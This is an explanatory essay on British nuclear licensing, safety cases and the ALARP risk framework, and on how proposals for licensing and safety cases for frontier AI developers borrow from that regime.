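# British Nuclear Licensing and Safety Cases as a Model for Regulating Frontier AI

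## What does a British nuclear site licence require, and who enforces it?

A company needs a nuclear site licence to install or operate a nuclear reactor in Great Britain. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's civil nuclear regulator, grants each licence to one company for one site and attaches safety conditions to it. Most conditions set goals and leave the company to choose how to meet them. The company must also make a written argument, called a safety case, that its plant is safe enough. Since about 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed licences, safety cases or both for companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

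People compare nuclear reactors with AI models, despite how different they are, because a regulator would face similar problems with each. A few companies build the technology, and they understand it better than the officials who have to check it. Sixteen companies hold Britain's licensed nuclear sites, of which there are about three dozen, according to the map in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for applicants, *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026). With both technologies, the accidents that people fear most are very rare or have not happened yet, but could do enormous harm. A regulator therefore cannot rely on a long record of accidents to adjust the rules, as road safety officials can.

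### From Windscale to ONR

British nuclear licensing grew out of an accident in October 1957, when a fire broke out in one of the two reactors that made plutonium for nuclear weapons at Windscale, on the coast of Cumberland. Radioactive iodine drifted over the surrounding farmland, and the authorities banned the sale of milk from an area of about 500 square kilometres. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran the reactors, had also judged their safety.

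Two years later Parliament passed the first licensing law, the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959, and the government set up the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate to administer it. The law left out the Authority's own sites, so it would not have covered the Windscale reactors. Parliament later consolidated the early legislation into the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, which is still the basis of the system.

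The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 added a general duty on all employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. Nuclear engineers usually call this ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep cutting risk until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. The 1974 Act also created the Health and Safety Executive, the general workplace regulator, which soon absorbed the nuclear inspectors. In 2011 the Executive turned its nuclear arm into an agency called ONR, which became a separate statutory body in April 2014 under the Energy Act 2013. The 2013 Act also replaced the main licensing sections of the 1965 Act, so much of the text that inspectors now enforce under the 1965 Act was written later.

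### The Nuclear Installations Act 1965

Section 1 of the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* bans anyone from using a site to install or operate a reactor unless a licence is in force for that site. Ministers can extend the ban to other kinds of nuclear plant, and have done so for fuel factories and spent fuel stores, among others. In England, Wales and Scotland, anyone who breaks the ban faces up to two years in prison, a fine or both.

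The law defines a reactor as any plant designed or adapted to produce atomic energy by fission, with a controlled chain reaction that can keep going without an extra source of neutrons. Size and purpose do not matter, so a small research reactor needs a licence just as a power station does. Reactors in ships and submarines do not need a licence, and neither do fusion plants.

Under section 3, only a company or other corporate body may hold a licence, and the licence cannot be transferred. If a new operator takes over the site, it has to apply for its own licence. A subsidiary has to show the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) that it is the "controlling mind" on the site, with its own authority over safety, even if its parent supplies the money. A licensee also needs secure control of the land. A power station may operate for 60 years or more and then take decades to decommission, and ONR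 warns that the licensee may need control of the land for several hundred years.

Section 4 gives ONR its widest power. When ONR grants a licence, it must attach whatever conditions it considers "necessary or desirable in the interests of safety", and it may add, change or remove conditions at any time afterwards. Parliament left technical matters, such as how thick a reactor vessel must be or how many pumps it needs, to the regulator, which can tighten the conditions without a new Act. If someone breaches a condition, both the company and the individual who committed the breach are guilty of an offence, again with a maximum of two years in prison.

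ONR can revoke a licence at any time, and a company can surrender one, but neither step ends the company's responsibility. That normally lasts until ONR gives written notice that nothing on the site poses a radiation danger any longer, or until a new licence takes effect. In the meantime, ONR can keep giving the former operator safety directions.

The Act also makes the licensee liable for accidents. Section 7 requires the licensee to ensure that no nuclear occurrence injures anyone, damages other people's property or significantly impairs the environment. Liability is strict, so victims must show that the occurrence caused their loss, but not that the licensee was careless. The licensee must hold insurance or other funds to meet claims, on terms the government has approved.

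In exchange, the law caps the company's liability. According to the Government Actuary's Department, which worked on the change, new international rules raised the cap for power stations from £140 million to €700 million in January 2022, rising by €100 million a year to €1.2 billion. On that timetable, the cap is €1.1 billion in 2026. Private insurers could not cover all of the larger risk, so the government agreed to sell operators an indemnity for personal injury claims made 10 to 30 years after an accident, according to *Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ)*, a page from UKGI, the state's corporate finance adviser. A very large accident could cost far more than the cap, and public funds or the victims would bear the excess.

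### The licence conditions

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to each licence. They range from fences and warning notices to decommissioning. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), a booklet for inspectors, fits all of them into 24 pages.

Many of the other conditions depend on condition 14, which covers safety documentation. It requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases for every phase of the plant's life, from design to decommissioning. In a safety case, the licensee sets out its reasons for concluding that a plant or system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions, and backs each reason with evidence. Condition 15 requires the licensee to periodically review and reassess its safety cases, because plants age and knowledge changes. ONR can also order a review of its choosing.

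Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance. The licensee derives operating rules from that case, such as a maximum temperature or a minimum number of working pumps, and its staff must keep the plant within them.

Condition 22 deals with modifications and experiments. A modification is any alteration to buildings, plant, operations, processes or safety cases, including repairs and replacements. The licensee must sort proposed changes by their importance for safety and document why they are safe, and ONR can require the licensee to get its consent before making the important ones.

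Condition 36, on organisational capability, requires the licensee to keep enough money and enough competent people to run the site safely. The licensee draws up a "nuclear baseline", which describes the structure, posts and skills the site needs, and uses it to assess any reorganisation or job cuts before making them.

Condition 31 is the most direct of the 36 conditions. If ONR directs the licensee to shut down a plant, operation or process, the licensee must do so within the time ONR sets and needs ONR's consent to restart it.

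The conditions share much of their wording. Typically, the licensee must "make and implement adequate arrangements" for some purpose, and ONR may require the licensee to submit any part of those arrangements for approval. Once ONR has approved a part, the licensee may not alter it without fresh approval. The company therefore writes most of its own safety rules, while ONR controls changes to the ones it considers most important.

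### Goals and prescriptions

This is goal-setting regulation, in which the regulator sets the required result and the operator chooses how to achieve it and justifies that choice. Prescriptive regulation instead specifies the means, such as a design feature or test. The Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors that most of the standard conditions are goal-setting and that the licensee should work out the details, since it remains responsible for safety.

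Condition 13 contains much the same requirement as both a prescriptive rule and a goal. It obliges the licensee to set up a nuclear safety committee to advise it on safety. Under paragraph 4, the prescriptive rule, the committee must have at least seven members, including at least one independent of the licensee's operation, and at least five must attend each meeting. Under paragraph 6, which sets the goal, the members' combined qualifications and experience must enable them to advise the company "authoritatively and, so far as is reasonably practicable, independently".

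An inspector can check paragraph 4 by counting the members, but a company could satisfy it with seven people who know nothing about reactors. Paragraph 6 prevents this only if the inspector can judge whether the members are good enough and is prepared to argue with a company that insists they are. Much the same trade-off exists throughout the system. Goals suit plants that differ from one another, so ONR does not have to rewrite its conditions for every new design. But the company has to work out and defend its own answer, and the regulator has to employ people who can judge whether that answer is good.

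### One plant from application to operation

A company that wants to build a power station with a reactor design new to Britain can begin with a Generic Design Assessment, an optional process in which ONR and the environmental regulators examine the design before anyone has chosen a site. Three small reactor designs, from Rolls-Royce SMR, GE Vernova Hitachi and Holtec, went through stages of this process in 2025/26.

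To enter licensing, a company needs a credible plan, a suitable site and an agreement to pay ONR's costs. When it applies, it must already have arrangements for eight "building block" conditions, including training, the safety committee, safety documentation and organisational capability. ONR may also ask for a period of "shadow working", in which the company runs itself as if it already held the licence while inspectors check how well its arrangements work. ONR must consult the environmental regulator before granting the licence. For some sites it can also direct the applicant to notify local public bodies. This power doesn't cover power stations that need government consent under electricity or planning law, but those bodies are consulted during the planning process. The Chief Nuclear Inspector, who is also ONR's chief executive, decides whether to grant the licence. A company refused a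 licence has no statutory right of appeal, but it can ask ONR to review the process or seek judicial review.

ONR can grant a licence once it is satisfied with the company and the site, before the full safety case for construction is ready. It sees advantages in licensing early, because the company then does its remaining design and safety work under the licence conditions. The licence alone does not let the company pour concrete for the reactor building. To do that, the company must pass a series of hold points, which are stages it may not go beyond without ONR's permission.

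Clearing the ground and putting up ordinary buildings need no permission from ONR. The first hold point typically comes before the company pours the first structural concrete for a building that matters to nuclear safety, since a flaw in the foundations could still be there when the reactor runs. The company submits a pre-construction safety report for the specific site, and this work starts only if ONR finds the report adequate. Further hold points come before the company brings nuclear fuel onto the site and tests the plant, and before first criticality, when the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. The company supplies a safety case for each stage. It also may not use the site for any activity that needs a licence until the government has approved its plan to pay for decommissioning.

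Hold points still apply after a plant starts generating. At Hartlepool, an ageing power station in north-east England, the graphite in the reactor cores loses weight over time. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) records that inspectors assessed an updated safety case for this loss and then lifted a hold point. This allowed the station to raise its core burn-up limits and run for longer.

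### Who enforces the licence

ONR had the equivalent of 658 full-time staff on average in 2025/26. It spent £105.7 million against a budget of £112.3 million, and £98.5 million of its income came from the nuclear industry. Median pay was about £87,000, a sign of what it costs to hire people who can challenge reactor engineers on technical questions.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) charges companies for the time its staff spend on them. Licensing work brought in £58.0 million, assessments of new designs £18.1 million and civil nuclear security £14.2 million. Two companies, which ONR does not name, paid £33.5 million and £22.4 million, together more than half of all its fees. ONR's dependence on them is less worrying because the charges are statutory, so they cannot take their business elsewhere. Taxpayers cover some of the work that ONR may not bill to industry, such as fire safety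 and prosecutions.

ONR usually starts enforcement with measures short of prosecution. It gives each site an attention level (routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced), and a higher level brings closer oversight and a plan for improvement. In 2025/26 it returned the Devonport naval dockyard to routine attention after sustained improvements in safety. Hartlepool began the year under enhanced attention, but a long outage of both reactors slowed its improvement plan, and ONR moved it to significantly enhanced attention as reportable events and other indicators worsened. That same year, inspectors lifted the hold point on its graphite. A safety case can be convincing on one technical question while the station is being run less and less well, so ONR needs separate ways of dealing with the two.

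Besides paying a site closer attention, inspectors can serve notices that order a company to fix a fault or stop a dangerous activity. ONR can also withhold consent at a hold point, order a shutdown under licence condition 31, prosecute, or revoke the licence. Directors and managers may also face trial if a safety offence results from their consent, connivance or neglect, and a court can disqualify a convicted director from running companies.

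In November 2025 a government taskforce recommended wide changes to nuclear regulation, and ministers have begun to act on them. One change is to ONR's sponsor in government. From 2014 this was the Department for Work and Pensions, which has no stake in whether Britain builds reactors. In July 2026 ministers announced that sponsorship would pass on 1 August to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which is responsible for getting new reactors built. ONR's inspectors still take the licensing decisions, but their sponsor is now the department with the strongest interest in licences being granted.

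## How does an operator show that a plant is safe enough, and how well does the method work?

A nuclear safety case is usually a large set of documents arranged in layers. A header document sets out the main claims, for example that the reactor can run safely at full power. The documents beneath it contain the arguments for each claim and the evidence for each argument, down to the inspection record of a single weld. ONR's inspectors judge the safety case against the Safety Assessment Principles, which include numerical targets. The current edition dates from 2014, and ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) is a draft of its replacement.

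### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose a company claims that it can keep its reactor cool if the station loses its connection to the grid. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so the cooling pumps still need power. The company argues that any two of its four diesel generators can run enough pumps, and that one fire cannot destroy all four generators because they are in separate buildings. Its evidence includes start-up tests, a flood study and calculations of how fast the fuel would heat up.

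Under the operating rules based on this case, staff might have to shut the reactor down if fewer than three generators are working. The claim holds only while the plant stays within those limits and the evidence remains correct, so a new estimate of sea levels could undermine it even if the plant has not changed.

Engineers also use probabilistic safety analysis to estimate how often accidents will happen. They list the events that could start an accident, trace what happens if each safety system works or fails, and multiply the probabilities. If the station loses grid power once in ten years, and all the backup generators fail on one such occasion in 10,000, then the reactor loses all power once in 100,000 years. The result is too low if one cause can produce both failures. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the grid connection and the tsunami that followed flooded the generators.

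For this reason ONR does not rely on probabilities alone. It expects "defence in depth", meaning several independent barriers, so that if one fails the next can still stop the accident or limit the harm. The company should show that any accident sequence that could release a lot of radioactive material is either physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely. Where knowledge is uncertain, it should make cautious assumptions. ONR also wants the safety case to be "balanced", covering the plant's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

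The licensee owns the safety case, and ONR wants the people directly responsible for safety to control its preparation. But in November 2025, a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton found in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that some companies outsource much of their assessment work, which sustains a consultancy business that "thrives on complexity". Before a case reaches ONR, people inside the company who did not write it should review it.

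ONR's inspectors check a sample of the safety case rather than every calculation, and they look harder where the hazard is high, the design is new, the evidence is uncertain or the company has been performing badly.

The licensee revises the case as the plant and the evidence change, and reviews all of it, typically every ten years. In October 2026 the Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report listed the periodic review at Sizewell B, Britain's newest working nuclear power station, among the areas needing improvement, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026).

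### The numerical targets

The targets grew out of the public inquiry into Sizewell B. In 1987 Sir Frank Layfield, who led it, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power is tolerable. The Executive's guidelines divide risks into three regions. For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between those levels, the risk is tolerable if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

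The 2014 edition of the Safety Assessment Principles turned this scheme into nine targets, each with a limit (the "basic safety level") and an objective (the "basic safety objective"). ONR expects a new plant to meet the limits. If an old plant exceeds one, its operator must show that it cannot practicably reduce the risk in the short term and must have a plan to reduce it later. Otherwise, ONR will consider shutting the plant down. Once a plant meets the objective, inspectors stop pressing for improvements, but the operator still has a legal duty to reduce risk.

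| Risk | Limit | Objective in the 2014 edition | Equivalent in the 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation dose to a person off site in normal operation | 1 mSv a year | 0.02 mSv a year | 0.1 mSv a year |
| One person's risk of death from accidents at the site | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| Accidents that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

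A millisievert (mSv) is a unit of radiation dose, and the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, mostly from natural sources and medical scans. The objective of 0.02 mSv is the dose estimated to carry the broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million. Radiation experts assume that each sievert (1,000 mSv) adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer, and that this added risk falls in proportion at lower doses. Dividing 1 in a million by 5% gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv, which is a quarter of the dose from a transatlantic flight.

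ONR plans to publish the new edition in December 2026, and by early December only the draft was out. ONR (2026) explained in its consultation document that "objectives" would become "regulatory focus levels", which mark the point below which inspectors stop asking for more and are not targets for companies. Fingleton had found that both companies and regulators treated the old numbers as goals. ONR also raised several of the dose figures fivefold or more but left unchanged both figures for accidents that kill 100 or more people.

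The new off-site figure does not fit the rest of the framework very well. On the same assumption about cancer, 0.1 mSv a year carries a risk of 5 in a million, five times the level the draft still gives as broadly acceptable. ONR justifies the figure on other grounds, including how accurately anyone can measure such doses and what people near nuclear sites might receive. It may revise the framework again once a government expert panel reports on tolerable risk.

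### A worked ALARP example

When a plant's risk falls between the limit and the objective, the company has to decide when it has done enough to reduce it. As an illustration, suppose an accident that would kill 100 people has a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, which is ONR's limit. An extra cooling system would cut that to 1 in a million a year, and the plant will run for another 40 years.

- Expected deaths averted: 100 × (1/100,000 − 1/1,000,000) × 40 = 0.036
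- Value at £2 million a life: 0.036 × £2 million = £72,000
- Spending ceiling with a gross-disproportion factor of 10: £72,000 × 10 = £720,000

The company should install the cooling system if it costs £500,000 but can decline, at least on this calculation, if it costs £5 million.

The £2 million is a round number close to the Department for Transport's value for preventing a road death. The Health and Safety Executive doubled the roads figure for cancer deaths in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), its general guide to decisions about risk. Radiation kills mainly through cancer, so the ceiling here could rise to £1.44 million.

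No statute sets the factor of 10. Fingleton reports that in practice companies and regulators use 10 for a plant at the limit and 1 for a plant at the objective. If the accident's probability were already 1 in 10 million a year, another tenfold cut would avert 0.00036 deaths, and with a factor of 1 the company would have to spend at most £720 on it.

The answer also depends on which harms the company counts. If the accident would cost £10 billion in evacuation and clean-up, the cooling system would avert an expected £3.6 million of it, 50 times the expected value of the lives saved in the example. The answer depends just as much on the estimated accident rate, and nobody can check a rate of 1 in 100,000 years by observing the plant.

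Perhaps for these reasons, ONR does not accept a safety argument based on cost-benefit analysis alone. Companies usually start from "relevant good practice", the measures that similar plants already use, and Fingleton found that most of their ALARP assessments contain no cost-benefit figures. ONR also tells inspectors not to accept a dangerous month just because the average risk over the year is low.

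### Do safety cases make plants safer?

Fingleton criticises much of the system but calls the industry's safety record "excellent". No British reactor has had an accident on the scale of the 1957 Windscale fire since licensing began. In October 2026 the Chief Nuclear Inspector judged the sector safe and secure but its performance "variable", nuclear-news reported. The inspector found shortfalls in industrial safety at Sellafield, and Dounreay continued to receive extra attention.

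This record cannot show how much safety cases contribute. If Britain had had about three dozen nuclear sites for 60 years, each with a risk exactly at the limit for accidents that kill 100 people, the expected number of such accidents would have been about 0.02. If the risk at every site had been ten times the limit, the chance of seeing none would still have been roughly 80%. Britain also had inspectors, strict liability and well-trained engineers throughout. The United States traditionally relied more on detailed rules, and its much larger fleet of power reactors has not had an accident that killed 100 people either.

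Little research has examined how well the method works. For a 2017 NASA report, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed about a dozen practitioners to find out whether safety cases and other assurance cases work. They found plausible reasons why these might work and many favourable opinions, but little resembling a controlled comparison. Ibrahim Habli, Rob Alexander and Richard Hawkins, who work on safety cases at the University of York, also acknowledged the lack of empirical evidence in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021).

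Defenders answer that this is equally true of the alternatives. No government will assign reactors at random to different kinds of regulation, and accidents are too rare to compare. They point instead to the problems that engineers find while preparing a case, before anything fails. That is reasonable, but it supports the analysis more than the document, since engineers could do the same analysis under prescriptive rules.

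The best-known failure of a safety case comes from military aviation. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared a safety case for the fleet, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the Nimrod Review (2009), concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years and treated the work as a paper exercise. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% unclassified.

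Defenders reply that this was a badly made safety case for an old aircraft, with no strong independent regulator to reject it. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep the method, but with shorter cases written mainly by the people who use the equipment. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage complacency. But everyone who was supposed to check the Nimrod case let it through, so a company can satisfy the formal requirement without doing the thinking it is meant to prompt.

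Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to try to show that it is unsafe. Defenders of safety cases say that independent reviewers can do this, and that authors can include objections in the case and answer them. Both help, but the authors and internal reviewers work for the company, which wants to run the plant. ONR's inspectors don't share that interest, but they see only a sample.

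### The Nuclear Regulatory Review

Fingleton's taskforce found some of the same faults in nuclear safety cases that Haddon-Cave had found in the Nimrod safety case. The documents had become so long and technical that people were "unable to see the wood for the trees". Approval for a single project could involve tens of thousands of pages of safety cases, environmental assessments and planning applications.

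Fingleton attributed much of this to fear of risk on both sides. Inspectors would say a proposal was not good enough without saying what would be. Companies found it cheaper to add another safety feature than to argue, and many had near-monopolies and little reason to control costs. Each addition became good practice for the next plant, so standards rose without any new evidence of danger. One company told the taskforce it had turned down a cheaper way of building because it believed its regulator would not like it, but the regulator said nobody had asked.

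For example, the case studies describe how Hitachi-GE added expensive air filters to its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor during ONR's design assessment, for a benefit of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Some inspectors also objected to how high spent fuel would be lifted in the same design, citing the 30-centimetre limit at Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor. One alternative would have needed a ramp structure 230 metres long. ONR accepted the original design after a long and costly argument.

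At Winfrith, a former research site in Dorset, a change of regulator interrupted asbestos removal. The operator had to get another licence even though its contractor already held one, and the 12-month delay cost about £8.5 million. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment pressed for a new building's earthquake protection to be in proportion to the risk, and saved about £94 million and nine months.

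Fingleton calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, but these examples do not show how much of that cost comes from safety regulation. The Winfrith dispute, for instance, was about asbestos. The taskforce also withheld the evidence behind its case studies so that companies could speak openly, which makes the case studies hard to check. They are evidence that the system sometimes demands too much, but weaker evidence of how often it does.

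### The reforms

The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle and promised to carry them out by the end of 2027. Minhinick points out in *Building our nuclear nation*, a commentary for the law firm Burges Salmon, that some will change as they are carried out. One of these was to replace the gross disproportion test with plain proportionality. In support, Fingleton noted that Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, had called the phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the law. Ministers instead promised, in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, and planned to settle the wording by the end of 2026. The definition could change the factor of 10 in the worked example, and therefore how much companies have to spend.

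Ministers also plan a Commission for Nuclear Regulation. Fingleton proposed a commission of five full-time members, chaired by the Chief Nuclear Inspector, that would have the final say on major safety, environmental and planning decisions. ONR would keep day-to-day enforcement at existing plants. The government says the Commission would settle questions on which regulators cannot agree. The government also wants ONR to be able to consider economic growth, climate and national security. ONR supports the Commission, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

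In June 2026 ONR replaced two of its guides to assessing safety cases with a single simpler one (ONR, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*). It wants companies to return to practical documents that their own staff use, much as Haddon-Cave recommended after the Nimrod accident. Other reforms are late. The expert panel on tolerable risk was due to report by June, but ONR was still waiting for its findings at the end of July. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations by the end of September.

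Much of the public opposition has been about wildlife. *Going nuclear*, an article by the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, quotes critics who say that Fingleton relied heavily on Hinkley Point C, the power station under construction in Somerset, and blamed nature for problems without examining the developer's own decisions. Others worry about safety. Some told the taskforce they feared for ONR's independence under a department that promotes nuclear power, and the taskforce made no recommendation on which department should sponsor ONR. Letting ONR weigh economic growth in its decisions could add to that fear.

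The government replies that it is not deregulating. It has not changed the legal dose limits or the assumption that even small doses carry some risk. But with its higher focus levels, ONR relies more on the companies' own estimates. Inspectors will stop seeking improvements below those levels only if the estimate is credible, and they need time and expertise to judge that. The union Prospect told Parliament that funding cuts had left its inspector members in "fire-fighting mode", according to the British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear*. The Environment Agency, which regulates nuclear sites alongside ONR, has told the Chancellor that finding enough nuclear experts will be "critical" to carrying out the reforms.

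## What has been proposed for frontier AI developers?

No British law requires a frontier AI developer to hold a licence or write a safety case. Researchers, campaigners and some developers have proposed both, but their proposals usually borrow only one part of the nuclear system, and none of the main ones copies all of it. Few mention ONR. They also draw on the regulation of medicines, aviation and the chemical industry.

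### Safety cases

The most detailed early proposal for regulators came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough before they deploy it, and perhaps before they train it. Reviewers would treat the system as unsafe unless the developer convincingly argued that it was safe.

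Their safety case has four components. The objectives are what the developer must show, the arguments explain why the system meets them, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets out the conditions in which the case holds. They illustrate these by sketching a case for an imaginary AI model that anyone with a free online account can use.

The sketch's objective is a yearly probability of less than 1 in 10 million that the model causes an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer makes an "inability argument", which Joshua Clymer and others had described earlier that year, that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried. The developer asks experts which capabilities would make a catastrophe possible and treats each one as a red line. One might be the ability to guide someone through making a biological weapon. The developer then tests the model and tries to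 show that it crosses none of the lines. The evidence includes the experts' conclusions, the test results, the code that produced them and a report from outside testers who tried to get the model to behave dangerously.

A model can become more capable after its release, as people find better prompts and connect it to other software. The scope therefore includes a margin for a year of such improvements and for some further training. Once these changes use up the margin, the developer must write a new case. A nuclear licensee also has to justify changes to its plant, but it usually makes those changes itself. An AI developer would have to keep track of what other people had learned to do with its model.

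1 in 10 million is also ONR's objective for accidents that kill 100 or more people. But ONR also sets a higher limit, and the ALARP duty applies between the two. The AI sketch has a single threshold between acceptable and unacceptable risk, so a developer whose risk was just below it would have no duty to do more, however cheap the next safeguard was.

Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a safety case like the one they sketch would be adequate, even for models close to those of 2024. An inability argument also fails once a model can do great harm. The developer would then have to argue that its safeguards work, or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe, and researchers did not yet know how to show either reliably.

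When Buhl and colleagues wrote, some companies already had "safety frameworks", in which they set out what dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Sixteen companies had promised to publish one by early 2025, and four had done so. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one. In a safety case, the company must also show that it followed its framework and explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable, including why the thresholds are in the right place.

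A regulator could begin by requiring developers to submit safety cases without the power to block a release. Officials would learn how to review them, and Parliament could add powers later if the risks grew. In a stricter version, the regulator would use the safety case to decide whether a developer had done enough to comply with the law. Buhl and colleagues cite ONR's guidance as a precedent for this version, alongside American nuclear regulation, petrochemical plants and railways. In these industries, they write, a regulator must approve a safety case before it licenses a facility.

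Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation can license a company early and then rely on hold points, which the company needs permission to pass. An AI regulator could similarly license a developer once, based on its organisation, and then ask for a new safety case at each important step in a model's life.

The alternative to safety cases is to write specific rules, such as a list of compulsory tests. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases adapt better to new systems and give developers a reason to invent better methods. Safety cases also leave the choice of safety measures to the companies, which know most about the technology. Rules are easier for outsiders to scrutinise, cost developers less to comply with and make enforcement more consistent. Companies can exploit either approach, by finding loopholes in rules or getting a weak safety case past a reviewer.

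The paper found no approach best in every case, so it listed conditions that favour safety cases: good rules are hard to specify, developers know much more than the regulator, and there are few developers, each able to bear the cost. It rated these conditions as likely to hold for frontier AI. It rated another condition, that the technology poses a high risk, as only "possible" because experts disagreed.

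The first of these conditions also makes safety cases harder to judge. ONR's inspectors can usually compare a proposal with relevant good practice at similar plants. If nobody knows which safety practices work for AI, regulators will struggle both to write good rules and to tell a good safety case from a bad one. That is a reason to start with the milder version, in which officials read the cases without yet having to rule on them.

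*Affirmative Safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, makes a related proposal that draws on nuclear safety in general. The regulator would set risk thresholds, and developers would have to show, before going ahead, that their work stays below them. The evidence would cover the company's security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies as well as the model itself. This makes the proposal more like a nuclear licence, which also covers the licensee's finances and staff.

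### Licences

A regulator can use a licence to stop a company from acting at all. Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing AI at two stages in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). A deployment licence would require a developer to show that it met safety standards before releasing a model widely. They compare this to medicines, which a company may sell only after proper testing.

They also saw reasons to license development. Someone could steal a dangerous model before its release, and a company may use a model internally for months without ever selling it. A development licence could require good security and a risk assessment before each large training run. It is a closer equivalent to a nuclear site licence, which a company needs long before it sells any electricity.

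In July 2023, when GPT-4 was the most capable model on the market, Anderljung and colleagues did not recommend licensing existing models. They thought licensing could burden developers excessively, and that it would be justified only if models came to pose severe enough risks to public safety, a condition that today's models might meet.

ControlAI, a London campaign group, went further in *A Narrow Path* (2024). It proposed separate licences for training powerful models, for running large amounts of computing power and for building applications that extend what a licensed model can do. A regulator could then act against a data centre even if the developer refused to cooperate. But several companies would share responsibility for one model. British nuclear law avoids this by holding the one licensee liable, even when a supplier was at fault.

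### Principles, rules and the role of AISI

A regulator has to decide how detailed its requirements should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Jonas Schuett and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments start with broad principles, watch closely how developers apply them and quickly build the regulator's expertise. As people learned which practices worked, the regulator would probably replace some principles with specific rules.

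The first stage of this plan resembles ONR's goal-setting regulation. The second has no formal counterpart in the nuclear licence, whose standard conditions are still mostly goals. In practice, though, some nuclear goals have come to work like rules. Fingleton found that one plant's extra safety features became the norm for the next. An AI regulator that planned its move from principles to rules could at least consult on each new rule and drop those that did not help.

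*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development in Britain. The regulator would be separate from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests AI models, but AISI would advise it. The paper bases this proposal on the history of British AI policy. Governments had told existing regulators to oversee the use of AI, but had left the development of models unregulated. The government elected in 2024 promised to fill this gap but has not yet introduced a bill.

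The other option is to make AISI the regulator. ONR's experience gives this some support, because goal-setting regulation depends on expert inspectors. AISI already employs AI experts, and a second body would have to compete with it to hire them. AISI is also a reasonable size for the job, since it receives £80 million a year, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), and that is about three-quarters of what ONR spends.

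The main objection is that AISI depends on goodwill. Developers choose to let it test their models before release, and they might share less with a body that could punish them. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Guardian, reports that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American models even if the regulator were a separate body. If they are right, separating the two bodies would not fully protect AISI. A legal right of access would make it less dependent on goodwill, at least for models that companies want to sell in Britain.

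AISI also helps companies evaluate their models, so as a regulator it might have to judge work it had advised on. This conflict would be milder than the one at Windscale, where the operator judged its own safety, but it is still a good reason to keep the licensing decision outside AISI, even if the regulator relies on AISI's tests.

### What developers do and want

Companies already use some of these ideas. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It also requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

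These reviews resemble hold points, and the halt system resembles ONR's power to order a shutdown, but OpenAI runs all of them and can change them when it likes. Buhl and colleagues had suggested that one team at a company write the safety case and another review it before the company's leaders decide. Nuclear licensees also review their own safety cases, but they then have to satisfy ONR.

Outsiders also depend on the company for information. On 30 November Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, complained that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had redacted much of the evidence published by an evaluator of its safety work. Byrne (2026) put a transcript of the exchange online in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

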